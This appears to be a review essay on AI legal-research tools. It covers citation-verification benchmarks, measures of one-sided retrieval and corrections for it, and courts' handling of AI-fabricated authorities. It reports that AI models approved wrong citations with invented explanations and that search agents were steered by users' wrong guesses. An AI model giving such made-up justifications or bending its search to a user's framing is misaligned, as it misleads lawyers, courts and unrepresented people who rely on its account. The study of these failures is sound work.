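In one example, a court had quoted the line "statements must be analyzed in context" from an earlier decision. Verma changed the page number in the citation to that of a page about competition among casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation, and its explanation was that the page "explicitly says" something similar, which is false. About two-thirds of the errors that GPT-5 missed came with an invented justification like this, which would mislead a lawyer who read only the model's explanation.

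A wrong page number is a small mistake if the statement appears elsewhere in the case. The misses matter more because they suggest that the models accept a page when it comes from the same dispute and uses the same vocabulary, and a misstated holding can look just as plausible.

Most of the altered citations included a quotation, and in 92 percent of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words did not appear on the page. An ordinary text search could have caught this. It makes sense to check quotations with conventional software, which would only have to allow for scanning errors and for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers use to mark their changes.

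Verma also told the models to check quotations and to reject pages that merely shared a topic with the statement. On court opinions, this raised the share of wrong pages they caught by 10 to 28 percentage points, but they also flagged more correct citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 78 percent of wrong pages, up from 59, but flagged 36 percent of correct citations, up from 12. Verma concludes that the instruction made models more sceptical but not more selective. Claude Opus 4.6 is a partial exception. It caught 52 percent of wrong pages, up from 37, with hardly any more false alarms, but it still missed nearly half.

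The labels may explain part of the gap. Three legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 84 to 88 percent of the time, so some of his "wrong" pages may have supported the statement. The analysts also sometimes disagreed with each other about support. Of the ten citations in each collection that all three labelled, they were unanimous on nine in one collection and eight in the other.

### Missing support and contradiction

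A source can fail to support a statement by contradicting it or by not addressing it. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, compared the two with a benchmark called PARCEL. It contains 3,396 short statements about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, written like the notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that …)". The decisions support about a quarter of the statements and contradict half. The remaining quarter have no basis in the decisions, because they mention a precedent the court never cited, an argument it never discussed, or a detail it never gave.

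Seven models read each decision in full and labelled the statements as supported, refuted or not found. They were right 81 to 97 percent of the time. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally, and the most dangerous one is to approve a statement that the decision does not support. Demir and Canbaz therefore calculate a false entailment rate:

FER = P(ŷ = 1 | y ∈ {−1, 0}).

Here *y* is the correct label and *ŷ* is the model's label, with 1 for supported, −1 for refuted and 0 for not found. The rate is the share of unsupported statements that the model labels as supported.

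| Model | All unsupported statements | Contradicted statements | Statements with no basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.5% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 4.0% | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.4% | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.2% | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9.0% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.2% | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Across all seven models, the rate was 4.3 percent for contradicted statements and 15.4 percent for statements with no basis. Each model's overall rate therefore depends on the mix of the two types, and PARCEL has twice as many contradicted statements as statements with no basis. If the proportions were reversed, GLM-4.7's overall rate would rise from 4.0 to 6.8 percent.

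A model can reject a contradicted statement once it finds one passage that conflicts with it. To reject a statement with no basis, it has to read the whole decision and conclude that nothing in it supports the statement. It may also supply the missing support from what it learned in training. In one case, the court said only that a driver had violated section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. Models often approved a statement that the case involved leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, which is what the section covers, though the court didn't say so. That mistake would do little harm because the statement is true, but the same error could lead a model to approve a familiar legal rule that the cited court never adopted.

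Models had the most trouble rejecting invented precedents, and were correct 72 percent of the time on average. They also had some trouble with statements that credited the majority's ruling to a dissent or the reverse, getting 86 percent of those right. Mistaking Scalia's cane passage for the Court's holding would be an error of this second kind.

Gemini 3 Flash's low rates may make it look better than it is. Demir and Canbaz used that model to extract sample statements from real briefs, and it apparently wrote the test statements too, which may have made them easier for it to judge.

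Machine verification of sources is also hard to evaluate by machine. In *L-MARS*, Yuan and Wang (2026) had one model check whether the sources cited by another supported each claim. On 50 questions about recent law, GPT-5.4-mini with built-in web search answered 90 percent correctly, but the checker found full support for only 23 percent of its cited claims. A simple system that retrieved documents before drafting an answer was equally accurate and scored 75 percent on support. In a separate test on bar exam questions, repairing dead links did not clearly improve support. The support figures are rough, because when people reviewed 65 of the checker's labels, their agreement with it fell short of a threshold Yuan and Wang had set in advance.

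### When no candidate fits

A research tool often has to choose among candidate sources, all of which may be wrong. Demir tested this with 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cited a case but left the description of its holding blank, and the model had to fill the blank from five holdings. Demir added the option "none" to every item, and in 1,670 items replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

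When the correct holding was missing, all six generative models often chose a wrong one, at rates ranging from 38 percent of items for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86 percent for GPT-4o-mini. Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of these, Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30 percent of the items where the correct one was missing. But it also answered "none" in 26 percent of the items where the correct holding was present, compared with fewer than 8 percent for every generative model.

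Two models can check each other. In PARCEL, 290 statements fooled at least three of the seven models, but only eight fooled all of them. Demir tried a rule that accepted Gemini 3.8 Flash's answer only when a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, and sent every other item to a person. On the 3,720 items he kept for this comparison, the rule cut wrong citations from 18.4 to 9.4 percent. Needless reviews, where an item went to a person although the correct holding was there, rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. The person's full workload would be larger, since it would also include the items that needed review.

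Whether the pair is better than Gemini alone depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. If it is *k* times as bad, Gemini alone scores 18.4*k* + 3.0 and the pair scores 9.4*k* + 12.7, where lower is better. The pair is therefore better once *k* is above about 1.1. In legal work *k* is probably far higher, since a needless review takes a few minutes and a wrong citation can lead to sanctions. But a high *k* also means much more human work. When Demir set it at ten, the best rule for most pairs of models sent more than half of the items to a person.

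### What a verified citation leaves unproved

The sixth check is whether a source is still good law. This requires a citator, a tool that lists later decisions about a case and shows whether any of them overruled it. Westlaw and Lexis sell citators. Free Law Project was still building a free one in May 2026.

Someone who uses a citator still has to read the decisions. One of the briefs in Liu and colleagues' benchmark cites *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, a 2004 decision whose judgment the same court later vacated "on other grounds". Both decisions are real, and a lookup would find them. But someone has to read the later decision to see which part of the earlier reasoning it left intact, and whether the earlier decision is still useful for the brief's point.

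A source can pass all six checks and still carry little weight. Verma notes that his test treats support as yes or no, whereas lawyers also ask whether a decision binds the court and how closely its facts match their own case. The Wisconsin statute in the e-bike answer could pass every check even though it has no force in New York. None of the checks would find the New York statute that the answer omits.

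## Can one-sided retrieval be measured and corrected?

Anyone who can repeat a search with different framings can measure whether the results change, even without knowing the right mix of sources. Measuring what a search left out is harder, because someone first has to list the authorities it should have found and decide which side each one supports. Some corrections have greatly helped certain models but made at least one model worse. Researchers have tested most of these corrections on material outside law.

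### One question in three versions

In the basic balanced-retrieval check, a researcher asks a tool a question neutrally and then from each side, and counts the sources it returns. Suppose 20 authorities bear on whether the park rule bars e-bikes. Twelve favour barring them and eight favour admitting them. A search tool returns ten authorities for each request, with these hypothetical results.

| Request | For barring | For admitting | Share for barring | Recall of the eight for admitting |
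|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Find authority that the rule bars e-bikes" | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 in 8 (12.5%) |
| "Does the rule bar e-bikes?" | 6 | 4 | 0.6 | 4 in 8 (50%) |
| "Find authority that the rule admits e-bikes" | 3 | 7 | 0.3 | 7 in 8 (87.5%) |

The framing gap is the difference between the two leaning requests:

framing gap = *s*₁ − *s*₂ = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6.

Here *s*₁ is the share of returned sources that favour barring when the request leans towards barring, and *s*₂ is the same share when the request leans towards admitting. A gap of 0 means the wording did not change this share, and a gap of 1 means every source favoured whichever side the user suggested.

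The last column gives recall, which in this check is the share of known adverse authorities that the tool returns:

recall = adverse authorities returned ÷ adverse authorities known.

For a lawyer who wants e-bikes barred, the eight authorities that favour admitting them are adverse. She sees one of the eight if she asks for support and four if she asks neutrally.

An auditor needs both numbers. A tool that returned nine sources for barring and one for admitting, no matter how the question was worded, would have a framing gap of zero but would still miss seven of the eight adverse authorities.

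An auditor should run every request more than once and see how much the neutral results vary, because a language model can respond differently to the same words. Chance could easily produce small gaps, but it would rarely produce splits as uneven as those in the table. A tool that drew ten of the 20 authorities at random would return nine or more for barring about once in 100 tries.

Some users want only one side, so a gap is not always a fault. The check is fairer when the request that leans one way still asks for an answer, as in "I think my e-bike isn't a vehicle under the park rule. Can you check?"

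Measuring recall requires a good list of adverse authorities, which existing benchmarks may not supply. According to *SG-LegalCite* (2026), a benchmark for Singapore law, legal citation retrieval systems typically look for the precedents that best support a judgment's reasoning. A tool could do this well and still be poor at finding precedents against that reasoning. A decided case is a better starting point because an auditor can combine the authorities in both sides' briefs with those in the judgment. For the time-limit question in *Mata*, the list would include *Fishman* and *Ireland*, the two decisions that Judge Castel relied on. An audit based on such a list measures recall only of known adverse authorities, since the list will miss any that the judge and both sides overlooked.

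### Where counter-evidence gets lost

An agent can return an adverse ruling without reading it. Xiao and Yu, who gave search agents a wrong guess about fictional facts, therefore recorded separately whether counter-evidence appeared in the results and whether the agent opened it. The two rates are related as follows:

P(opened) = P(found) × P(opened | found).

For Qwen3-Next, the wrong guess lowered the product from about 0.58 to about 0.26, mostly because the agent opened less of what it found. An audit of the search results alone would have shown only a modest drop.

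They also classified each search by whether its results page held more documents for the suggested name or for the correct one. When the user offered no guess, 40 percent of GPT-5.6 Luna's searches favoured the name later used as the wrong guess, and 41 percent favoured the correct one. When the user offered the wrong guess, the figures were 84 and 9 percent. Claude Opus 5's searches shifted much less, from 39 and 36 percent to 46 and 32 percent. This measure is like a framing gap for individual queries, and an engineer can use it to see that the problem started before the agent read anything.

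To check for order effects, an auditor swaps two search results and leaves everything else alone. Xiao and Yu define the effect as the rate of wrong answers when the misleading document comes first, minus the rate when the accurate one does. Often no one can say which reading of the park rule is correct, so an auditor would count how often the conclusion agrees with whichever ruling came first:

order effect = P(concludes "barred" | ruling for barring first) − P(concludes "barred" | ruling for admitting first).

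This check requires control over the search results, which ordinary users of a commercial product don't have. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents an open testing framework that provides this control. An auditor can give an agent a search tool with fixed results, then change one other part of the system at a time.

In his demonstration, Hagar changed only a short note about the user in the system's memory. Six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, over 3,000 trials. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media shifted citations politically to the right and raised citation of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points. The questions and search results stayed the same, so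 the whole change came from how the models chose among the sources.

That result shows a weakness in the three-version check. If a tool's memory records that a lawyer usually represents cyclists, the tool might favour the cyclists' side even when she asks a neutral question. The experiment did not involve legal sources, but an auditor of a legal tool should repeat the neutral request with its memory cleared.

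Some audits look only at the finished answer. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) classes an answer to a debate question as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for the view implied by the question and at least one against. GPT-5's deep research mode was one-sided on 54.7 percent of debate questions, and Copilot's equivalent on 94.8 percent. The products have changed since. The measure is also crude, because it would pass an answer that cited the nine authorities for barring e-bikes and mentioned the one for admitting them, but fail an answer that accurately reported that all the evidence pointed one way.

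### Who decides which side a source is on

All of these measures except the order effect require someone to label each source as for or against a reading. Xiao and Yu avoided this step by writing the documents themselves, so they knew which name each one supported, but nobody can do that for real law.

Even a careful reader may not be able to tell which side a ruling supports. Suppose a judge holds that an e-bike is a vehicle but that a city permit allows it in the park. The ruling supports one side on what "vehicle" means and the other on whether the rider may enter. The labeller therefore needs a precise question, and a label made for one question may be wrong for another.

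*CaseFacts* (2026) shows one workable scheme, which labels claims as supported, refuted or overruled. The benchmark includes 3,299 United States Supreme Court cases with expert summaries of the facts, the question and the conclusion. The "overruled" label is valuable because a ruling that no longer counts shouldn't add to either side. But *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) calls the automatic detection of overturned decisions an unresolved research problem, and cites an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8 percent of lower-court decisions.

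There is little direct evidence on how well lawyers would agree about which side a judgment helps, but a related task suggests that agreement would be imperfect. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), pairs of annotators marked passages in ten judgments by function. Their agreement averaged 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They agreed well on background facts (0.88) but much less on legal analysis (0.57), the part a reader would need to interpret to say which side a judgment helps.

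Software can quickly label which side a document takes. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to mark documents on controversial public questions as supporting, opposing or neutral, and tested it on topics it hadn't seen. It scored 0.889 out of 1 on macro-F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and is averaged across the three labels. It did better on neutral documents (0.973) than on supporting (0.856) or opposing ones (0.848), and in most of its errors it mistook one side for the other. Legal documents would probably be harder to label, since judges set out arguments they go on to reject.

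Such errors make a tool look fairer than it is. If a labeller puts a fraction *e* of the sources on the wrong side, regardless of which side they are on, then

measured gap = (1 − 2*e*) × true gap.

With 15 percent of labels reversed, the park example's gap of 0.6 would appear as 0.42. An auditor can estimate *e* by having lawyers check a sample of the labels, and then correct for it.

### Instructions to look for counter-evidence

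The easiest correction is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions. Xiao and Yu tested two versions. In one, they told the agent to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis" before answering. In the other, they told it to open at least one source for each candidate answer it had seen. The table shows the change in percentage points compared with trials that had the same wrong guess but no added instruction.

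| Model | Seek counter-evidence: trials that opened it | Seek counter-evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: trials that opened counter-evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
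| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The instruction to seek counter-evidence restored 40 of the 42 points that Sol had lost because of the wrong guess. Luna and Qwen3-Next regained about two-thirds of what they had lost. Sonnet 4.6 had lost nothing and stayed about the same.

The instruction to read both sides was weaker for every model it helped, perhaps because its wording covers only the candidate answers an agent has already seen. If the first search turned up only the user's suggestion, the agent could follow the instruction without ever looking for another name.

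MiniMax opened more counter-evidence and became less accurate. Even without the instruction, it had often read the correct name and still given the wrong one, so a shortage of documents was not its main problem. The instruction may also have backfired when MiniMax already favoured the correct name, because searching for evidence against that name would have led it to documents naming the wrong person. The experiment cannot confirm this explanation.

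GLM-5 gained 30.1 points although it opened hardly any more counter-evidence. It was already reading the right documents in most trials, and the instruction seems to have changed how it used them. Part of the gain may also have come from choosing an answer more often, since it had chosen none in 22 percent of the trials with the wrong guess.

So an auditor can't judge a correction only by the documents an agent opens, but also has to check the answers, separately for each model. Xiao and Yu call these tests exploratory. They tried the instructions on only six models, and the user's guess was always wrong, so the table doesn't show what the instructions would do when the user is right.

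Jhaveri and colleagues tested two instructions in their number game. Under "think in opposites", the player proposes a set that reverses some property of the last one. Under "dual goal", the player looks for two rules, one for sets called DAX and one for all other sets, called MED. The player then hears "MED" instead of "no", so a failed guess counts as information about the second rule. For Qwen3-32B with step-by-step reasoning, success rose from 41 percent to 61 percent with opposites and 60 percent with dual goals.

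The dual-goal idea would be easy to adapt to legal research. A user could ask for two lists, one of authorities for barring e-bikes and one of authorities for admitting them, instead of asking whether authority supports barring them. Authorities on either side would then count as results, rather than as failures to find support for the other side. This is only an analogy, because the number game involves no documents.

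They also recorded a model's tests under the opposites instruction, then trained the model to produce similar tests without it, so that users wouldn't have to ask. After this training, Qwen3-8B solved more of the number games and also improved on a puzzle about which objects switch on a machine, though less than when it received the instruction directly. On one set of hard mathematics problems, where it could retry after being told an answer was wrong, it eventually solved 60 percent, up from 33 percent. The gains for the 32-billion-parameter model were too small to distinguish from chance. This training might be useful for search agents, whose users rarely know to ask for counter-evidence, but someone would need to test that.

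### Rules for choosing the documents

Another approach leaves the model alone and changes which documents it receives. Many search systems use maximal marginal relevance, a method that picks documents one at a time and penalises each candidate for resembling those already picked. The next document is the one with the highest score on

λ · Sim(*d*, *q*) − (1 − λ) · max Sim(*d*, *dⱼ*).

The first term measures how closely document *d* matches the query *q*, and the second measures how closely *d* matches the most similar document already selected, *dⱼ*. The number λ sets the trade-off between them.

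Suppose λ is 0.5 and the system has already picked a ruling that bars e-bikes. A second ruling for barring them scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.8 for similarity to the first, which gives 0.45 − 0.40 = 0.05. A ruling for admitting e-bikes scores 0.7 and 0.3, which gives 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20, so it ranks above the near-duplicate. But a newspaper column that supports the ban in different words might score 0.7 and 0.2, which gives 0.25, and the system would pick the column instead. The method favours documents that differ in content from those already picked, even if they take the same side.

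Pang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Legal-R1*, adapted the method for Chinese criminal law. Their system first gives each case a base score that combines relevance with the rank of the court:

Base(*d*) = α · Rel(*d*) + (1 − α) · Auth(*d*).

It then lowers a case's score if its sentence is about as severe as that of a case already selected. Under this scoring, a high court judgment can rank above a closer match from a local court, which addresses a weakness of ordinary search ranking. But the method measures diversity by punishment, so two theft cases that ended in six months and five years in prison count as different even if both judges read the statute the same way.

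In their tests, adding the reranking stage raised the trained system's average score on two Chinese legal benchmarks only slightly, from 59.55 to 60.28, and lowered the untrained model's from 55.91 to 54.67. Those scores measure performance on legal tasks, so they don't show whether the selection of cases became less one-sided. To apply the idea to readings of a text, an engineer would have to replace each case's sentence with a label for each source's side.

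Yang and colleagues did use such labels, in a test on 210 controversial questions. They first skewed a document collection by adding documents that argued for only one side. Human reviewers checked 252 of the 588 added documents and judged that all 252 contained verifiable claims supported by their sources, so a fact-checker would have had little reason to remove them.

The correction takes the top 20 search results, labels each one, and passes the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one. If a side has too few, the system looks as far down as the fiftieth result. It can also add an instruction that warns the model that the material may be unbalanced. They scored the answers as

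*s* = (supporting answers − opposing answers) ÷ all answers that could be scored,

so that +1 means every answer supported the proposition and −1 means every answer opposed it. The table shows the results when the added material made up an average of 18.9 percent of the documents arguing about each topic.

| How the system chose five documents | Collection skewed towards support | Collection skewed towards opposition |
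|---|---|---|
| Top five results | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Top five, with the warning | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Random five from the top 20 | +0.330 | −0.234 |
| Maximal marginal relevance | +0.197 | −0.148 |
| Two, two and one | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Two, two and one, with the warning | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The warning alone had little effect, presumably because it could not supply the missing arguments. Changing the documents produced most of the improvement, and doing both brought the average close to zero. Maximal marginal relevance included slightly fewer of the added documents than the quota did, but left a larger skew towards opposition. On the supporting side, the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error.

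The average score can be near zero even when individual answers are one-sided, for example if half strongly support their proposition and half strongly oppose it. A separate comparison on the unskewed collection is more informative about individual answers. An automated judge's rating of how well the answers covered the arguments rose from 4.0 to 4.5 out of 5, with no clear change in accuracy.

The quota applies only to what the search has found. If the user's framing has shaped the query, as it did for Luna and Sol, the top 50 results may contain nothing for the other side. A sensible design would search from both sides first and then select from the combined results, but none of these experiments tested this.

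### The problem of false balance

The quota can misrepresent unequal evidence because it gives each side two places whether the 20 authorities on e-bikes divide 12 to 8 or 18 to 2. With an 18 to 2 split, the reading supported by a tenth of the authorities would get half of the places reserved for the two sides. A reader who saw two authorities for each reading could easily conclude that the law is unsettled when it isn't.

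A quota is riskier when a question has a correct answer. On medical questions like those of Amirshahi and colleagues, it would replace accurate passages with misleading ones. Yang and colleagues tested only questions with no single accepted answer, so their results don't show that a quota is safe for questions that have one.

Counting authorities also ignores how much legal weight each one carries. Suppose one of the eight authorities for admitting e-bikes is a ruling by New York's highest court on the same words, and the other seven come from other states. A tool that found only the New York ruling would have a recall of 1 in 8, and a tool that found only the other seven would have a recall of 7 in 8, though the first tool would be far more useful in a New York court, where the ruling is binding. Counting the binding ruling ten times as much as each of the others would reverse the ranking,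 with scores of 10/17 (59 percent) and 7/17 (41 percent). But the choice of ten is arbitrary, so it seems better to report recall of binding authorities separately and expect tools to find all of them.

This objection is a good reason to reject fixed quotas as a general rule, but it applies less to the framing gap, which doesn't require equal numbers. It requires only that two people hoping for opposite answers see much the same law. If the authorities divide 18 to 2 and a tool returns nine from the larger side and one from the smaller in response to all three requests, its gap is zero and its mix is accurate.

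Defenders of balancing can also distinguish what an agent reads from what it reports. A researcher has to read the opposing authorities to find out that they are weak. The agent can then report that 18 authorities favour one reading, that two trial courts in other states went the other way, and that neither decision binds a New York judge. A minimum for each side is enough for this. The agent could be required to read the one or two weightiest sources on each side and choose the rest by authority and relevance.

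Coan and Surden's argument about judgment raises a problem for measuring recall, because which authorities belong on the list depends on how one thinks texts should be interpreted. A tool could find everything on a textualist's list, and a purposivist would still call its results one-sided because the list left out the council's debates. Anyone who reports recall should therefore publish the list and explain what kinds of evidence it covers. The framing gap largely avoids this problem because it compares a tool with itself.

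### The lawyer's duty to disclose adverse authority

American lawyers work under a rule that requires some counter-evidence, but not equal numbers of sources on each side. States adapt their rules from the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct. Under Model Rule 3.3(a)(2), a lawyer must not knowingly withhold from the court legal authority in the controlling jurisdiction that she knows is directly adverse to her client's position and that the other side has not disclosed. She may still argue that the authority is wrong or doesn't apply.

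The rule avoids false balance because the duty to disclose depends first on an authority's weight. In the park example, a lawyer for the city would have to disclose the ruling by New York's highest court if her opponent had missed it, but she would not have to mention the decisions from other states.

However, it covers very little of the evidence that a one-sided search can miss. It would normally not cover the council's debates, dictionary definitions or the wardens' past practice. Lawyers could even argue about whether it covers *Ireland*, which did not bind Judge Castel. It also applies only to lawyers who appear before a court or similar body, so it does not protect a park warden or cyclist who asks a chatbot what the rule means.

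The rule's knowledge requirement matters most for AI research. If an agent never finds the adverse ruling, the lawyer may not know of anything to disclose, so she can comply with this rule while the court hears only one side. Her duty of competence may still require a better search.

A search tool could apply the same standard without the knowledge requirement. Whatever the user asked, it would run a separate search for binding authority against the proposed conclusion and report what it found, or say that it found none. An auditor could test the tool on decided cases with known binding authorities on the losing side, and count how many of them it returned when the request favored the winning side.

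## Do duties and sanctions on human readers suffice?

Duties and sanctions have not kept invented authorities out of court, although nobody knows how many more would be filed if judges did nothing. Punishment works best against lawyers with alert opponents. It is much less effective against people who represent themselves, and it usually comes too late when a judge or government adviser relies on the false source.

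### What the count of decisions can show

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, hoped in 2023 that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers against the same mistake. In May 2025 he called that hope naive (Willison, 2025). By then Damien Charlotin's database held 116 cases, 20 of them from that month.

The database has grown quickly since then. The December figure below comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The figure for 10 October comes from Vaquill AI (2026), which sells legal data, and the latest comes from Demir.

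| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| 25 May 2025 | 116 |
| 29 December 2025 | about 712 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 19 October 2026 | 2,203 |

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally lists a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system made up, though it includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. An entry doesn't necessarily mean that the court punished anyone, since many judges only gave a warning.

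The table exaggerates the growth in 2026 because Charlotin also keeps finding older decisions. Of the 2,203 matters, 1,264 date from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. Only about 712 of those 939 were in the database at the end of 2025, so he must have added more than 200 later. Still, courts produced more of these decisions in under ten months of 2026 than in all earlier years combined.

The 933 matters involving a real authority cited for the wrong point are 42 percent of the total. Even judges who investigate a filing closely may not count such errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reprints a ruling by Gabriel Gorenstein, a magistrate judge in New York. He counted a citation as fabricated only if nobody could find the case or it had nothing to do with the point. He left out cases on the right topic whose holdings the lawyer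 had "completely mischaracterized", though he called such citations grossly misleading.

None of these figures can show whether sanctions deter people, because the count depends on several things at once:

decisions recorded = *F* × *e* × *d*.

Here *F* is the number of filings that people prepare with AI, *e* is the share of them that contain a false authority, and *d* is the share of those that a court notices and discusses in a decision Charlotin can find. Sanctions are supposed to lower *e*. Suppose people file 10,000 documents prepared with AI in one year, 10 percent contain a false authority, and courts report 10 percent of those. The database gains 100 decisions. The next year people file 40,000, 5 percent contain a false authority, and courts report 15 percent of those. It gains 300 decisions, even though the error rate has halved.

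Both *F* and *d* have probably risen. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Judges and opposing lawyers also know what to look for now. But much still goes uncounted. Courts miss some false citations or don't mention them. Also, most American decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions Noting Suspected AI* (2026) points out, rarely reach the databases that Charlotin and others can search.

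The figures for American lawyers give some reason for optimism. Vaquill AI counted 4 entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by 10 October 2026. The number grew almost fifteenfold in 2025, while the annual pace in 2026 is a little more than double the 2025 total. Lawyers may have become more careful. But judges may also no longer write about every incident, or the first jump may look so steep only because it started from 14. Whatever the explanation, publicity and a few fines did not quickly end the problem.

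A better test would check every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained. Researchers could compare a state that tightened its rules with one that did not, before and after the change. The automated checkers that Liu and colleagues tested could do the first pass, and people could review the citations they flag.

### What lawyers did instead of reading

The *Flycatcher* lawyer said he had used three rounds of AI review, but 14 of the 60 cases in his brief did not exist, according to National Law Review (2026), and he had misattributed quotations to other cases. When Judge Failla ordered him to explain, his response contained another false citation. He then filed a proposed reply brief with another invented case while she was still deciding what to do about the original brief.

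In February 2026 Judge Failla entered default judgment against the lawyer's client, so the client lost the lawsuit because of the lawyer's conduct. She needed to find only that he was aware of a high probability that his method would produce fake cases and used it anyway, not that he knew the cases were fake. This matters for deterrence because a lawyer cannot escape a finding of bad faith just by choosing not to find out whether the cases are real.

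The Louisiana lawyer who had Claude correct his brief seems to have assumed that the false quotations his clerk found were the only problem and that Claude had fixed it, though finding several gave him good reason to doubt the rest of the document. Judge Jerry Edwards Jr. fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on using AI, The Straits Times reports. The judge also granted part of the motion, so some of the lawyer's argument was sound despite its sources.

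Removing a false citation can make the error harder to detect. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, as Vaquill AI describes it, a revised filing dropped the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported. The federal court in Oregon held that this was not a correction and called it a coverup. A reader of the revised filing would have had no citation to look up and no sign that those statements might be wrong.

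False citations also get through when several people work on a document and each assumes that someone else has read the sources. The High Court in London dealt with two such filings together in June 2025. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*, a barrister had cited five non-existent cases in a housing claim, and the solicitors working with her did not catch them. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 authorities cited for the claimant did not exist. The claimant had done the research himself with AI tools, and his solicitor relied on him to get the law right.

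Lee's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* notes that the High Court stressed leadership, training and regulation across the profession as well as individual responsibility. That makes sense when several people contribute to a failure. A fine punishes whoever signed the document, but a firm can also assign someone to open each source before the document goes out. The Straits Times reports that Judge Sharion Aycock in Mississippi faced a similar problem in 2026 and warned about lawyers who act as a "rubberstamp" for colleagues from elsewhere.

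A person can now end up citing an invented case without choosing to use a chatbot. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited an imaginary precedent. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. Two High Court judges called the explanation for the error "unsatisfactory". A workplace ban on chatbots would not prevent this mistake, but trying to read the case before citing it would.

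Other lawyers claim to have checked when they have not. In the case before Judge Gorenstein, Tricia Lindsay swore that she "manually" compares case names and references with legal databases. He concluded that she could not have done so, because a check would have exposed the fakes at once, and fined her $2,500. Two months after he first ordered her to explain herself, she had filed a brief in the Second Circuit with two fabricated citations. In October 2025 she filed objections containing another eight citations that her opponent identified as false.

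She is not the only repeat offender. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* describes a New York lawsuit in which a court had already imposed a financial penalty and restricted further motions. The plaintiff then filed many more motions, nearly all with signs of AI fabrication, and the brief opposing further sanctions also cited invented cases. These examples show that an order to explain does not always change behaviour. They cannot show how many other lawyers changed their habits after a first warning, because the database does not record when a lawyer starts reading the cases.

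### Why people without lawyers are badly placed to check

Most of the known filings come from people who represent themselves. Vaquill AI found that they account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries in Charlotin's database, or 59 percent. In *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, Macintosh Zheng (2026) traced the filings in 87 of 111 decisions (78 percent) to them. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) puts 64 of his 100 British entries in this group, which he defines to include lawyers acting for themselves and companies without a lawyer.

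Lee warns that his figures do not give comparative rates of error, because self-represented people may file more documents prepared with AI, or judges may check their filings more closely. The proportions still show that a rule enforced only through lawyers' licences would not reach most of the people whom courts have caught.

Among lawyers, the burden falls mostly on small practices. Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were lawyers working alone and another 40 percent were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. She attributes the problem partly to heavy caseloads and a lack of support. But small practices also make up most of the American profession, and nobody has compared these figures with small practices' share of all court filings. Larger firms may also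 be better at catching their errors before anyone else sees them.

A lawyer who skips the reading knows how to do it, but Macintosh Zheng argues that someone without legal training has no reason to suspect that a confident, well-formatted list of cases might be invented. Zheng is building a citation checker, so he has an interest in the argument, but it is hard to dispute. Telling such a person to read the cases solves only part of the problem. The woman with the e-bike could look up a decision, find that it exists, and quote a passage in her favour without noticing that it comes from a dissent. She may not know that a later statute could have changed the rule, or what kind of tool she could use to check.

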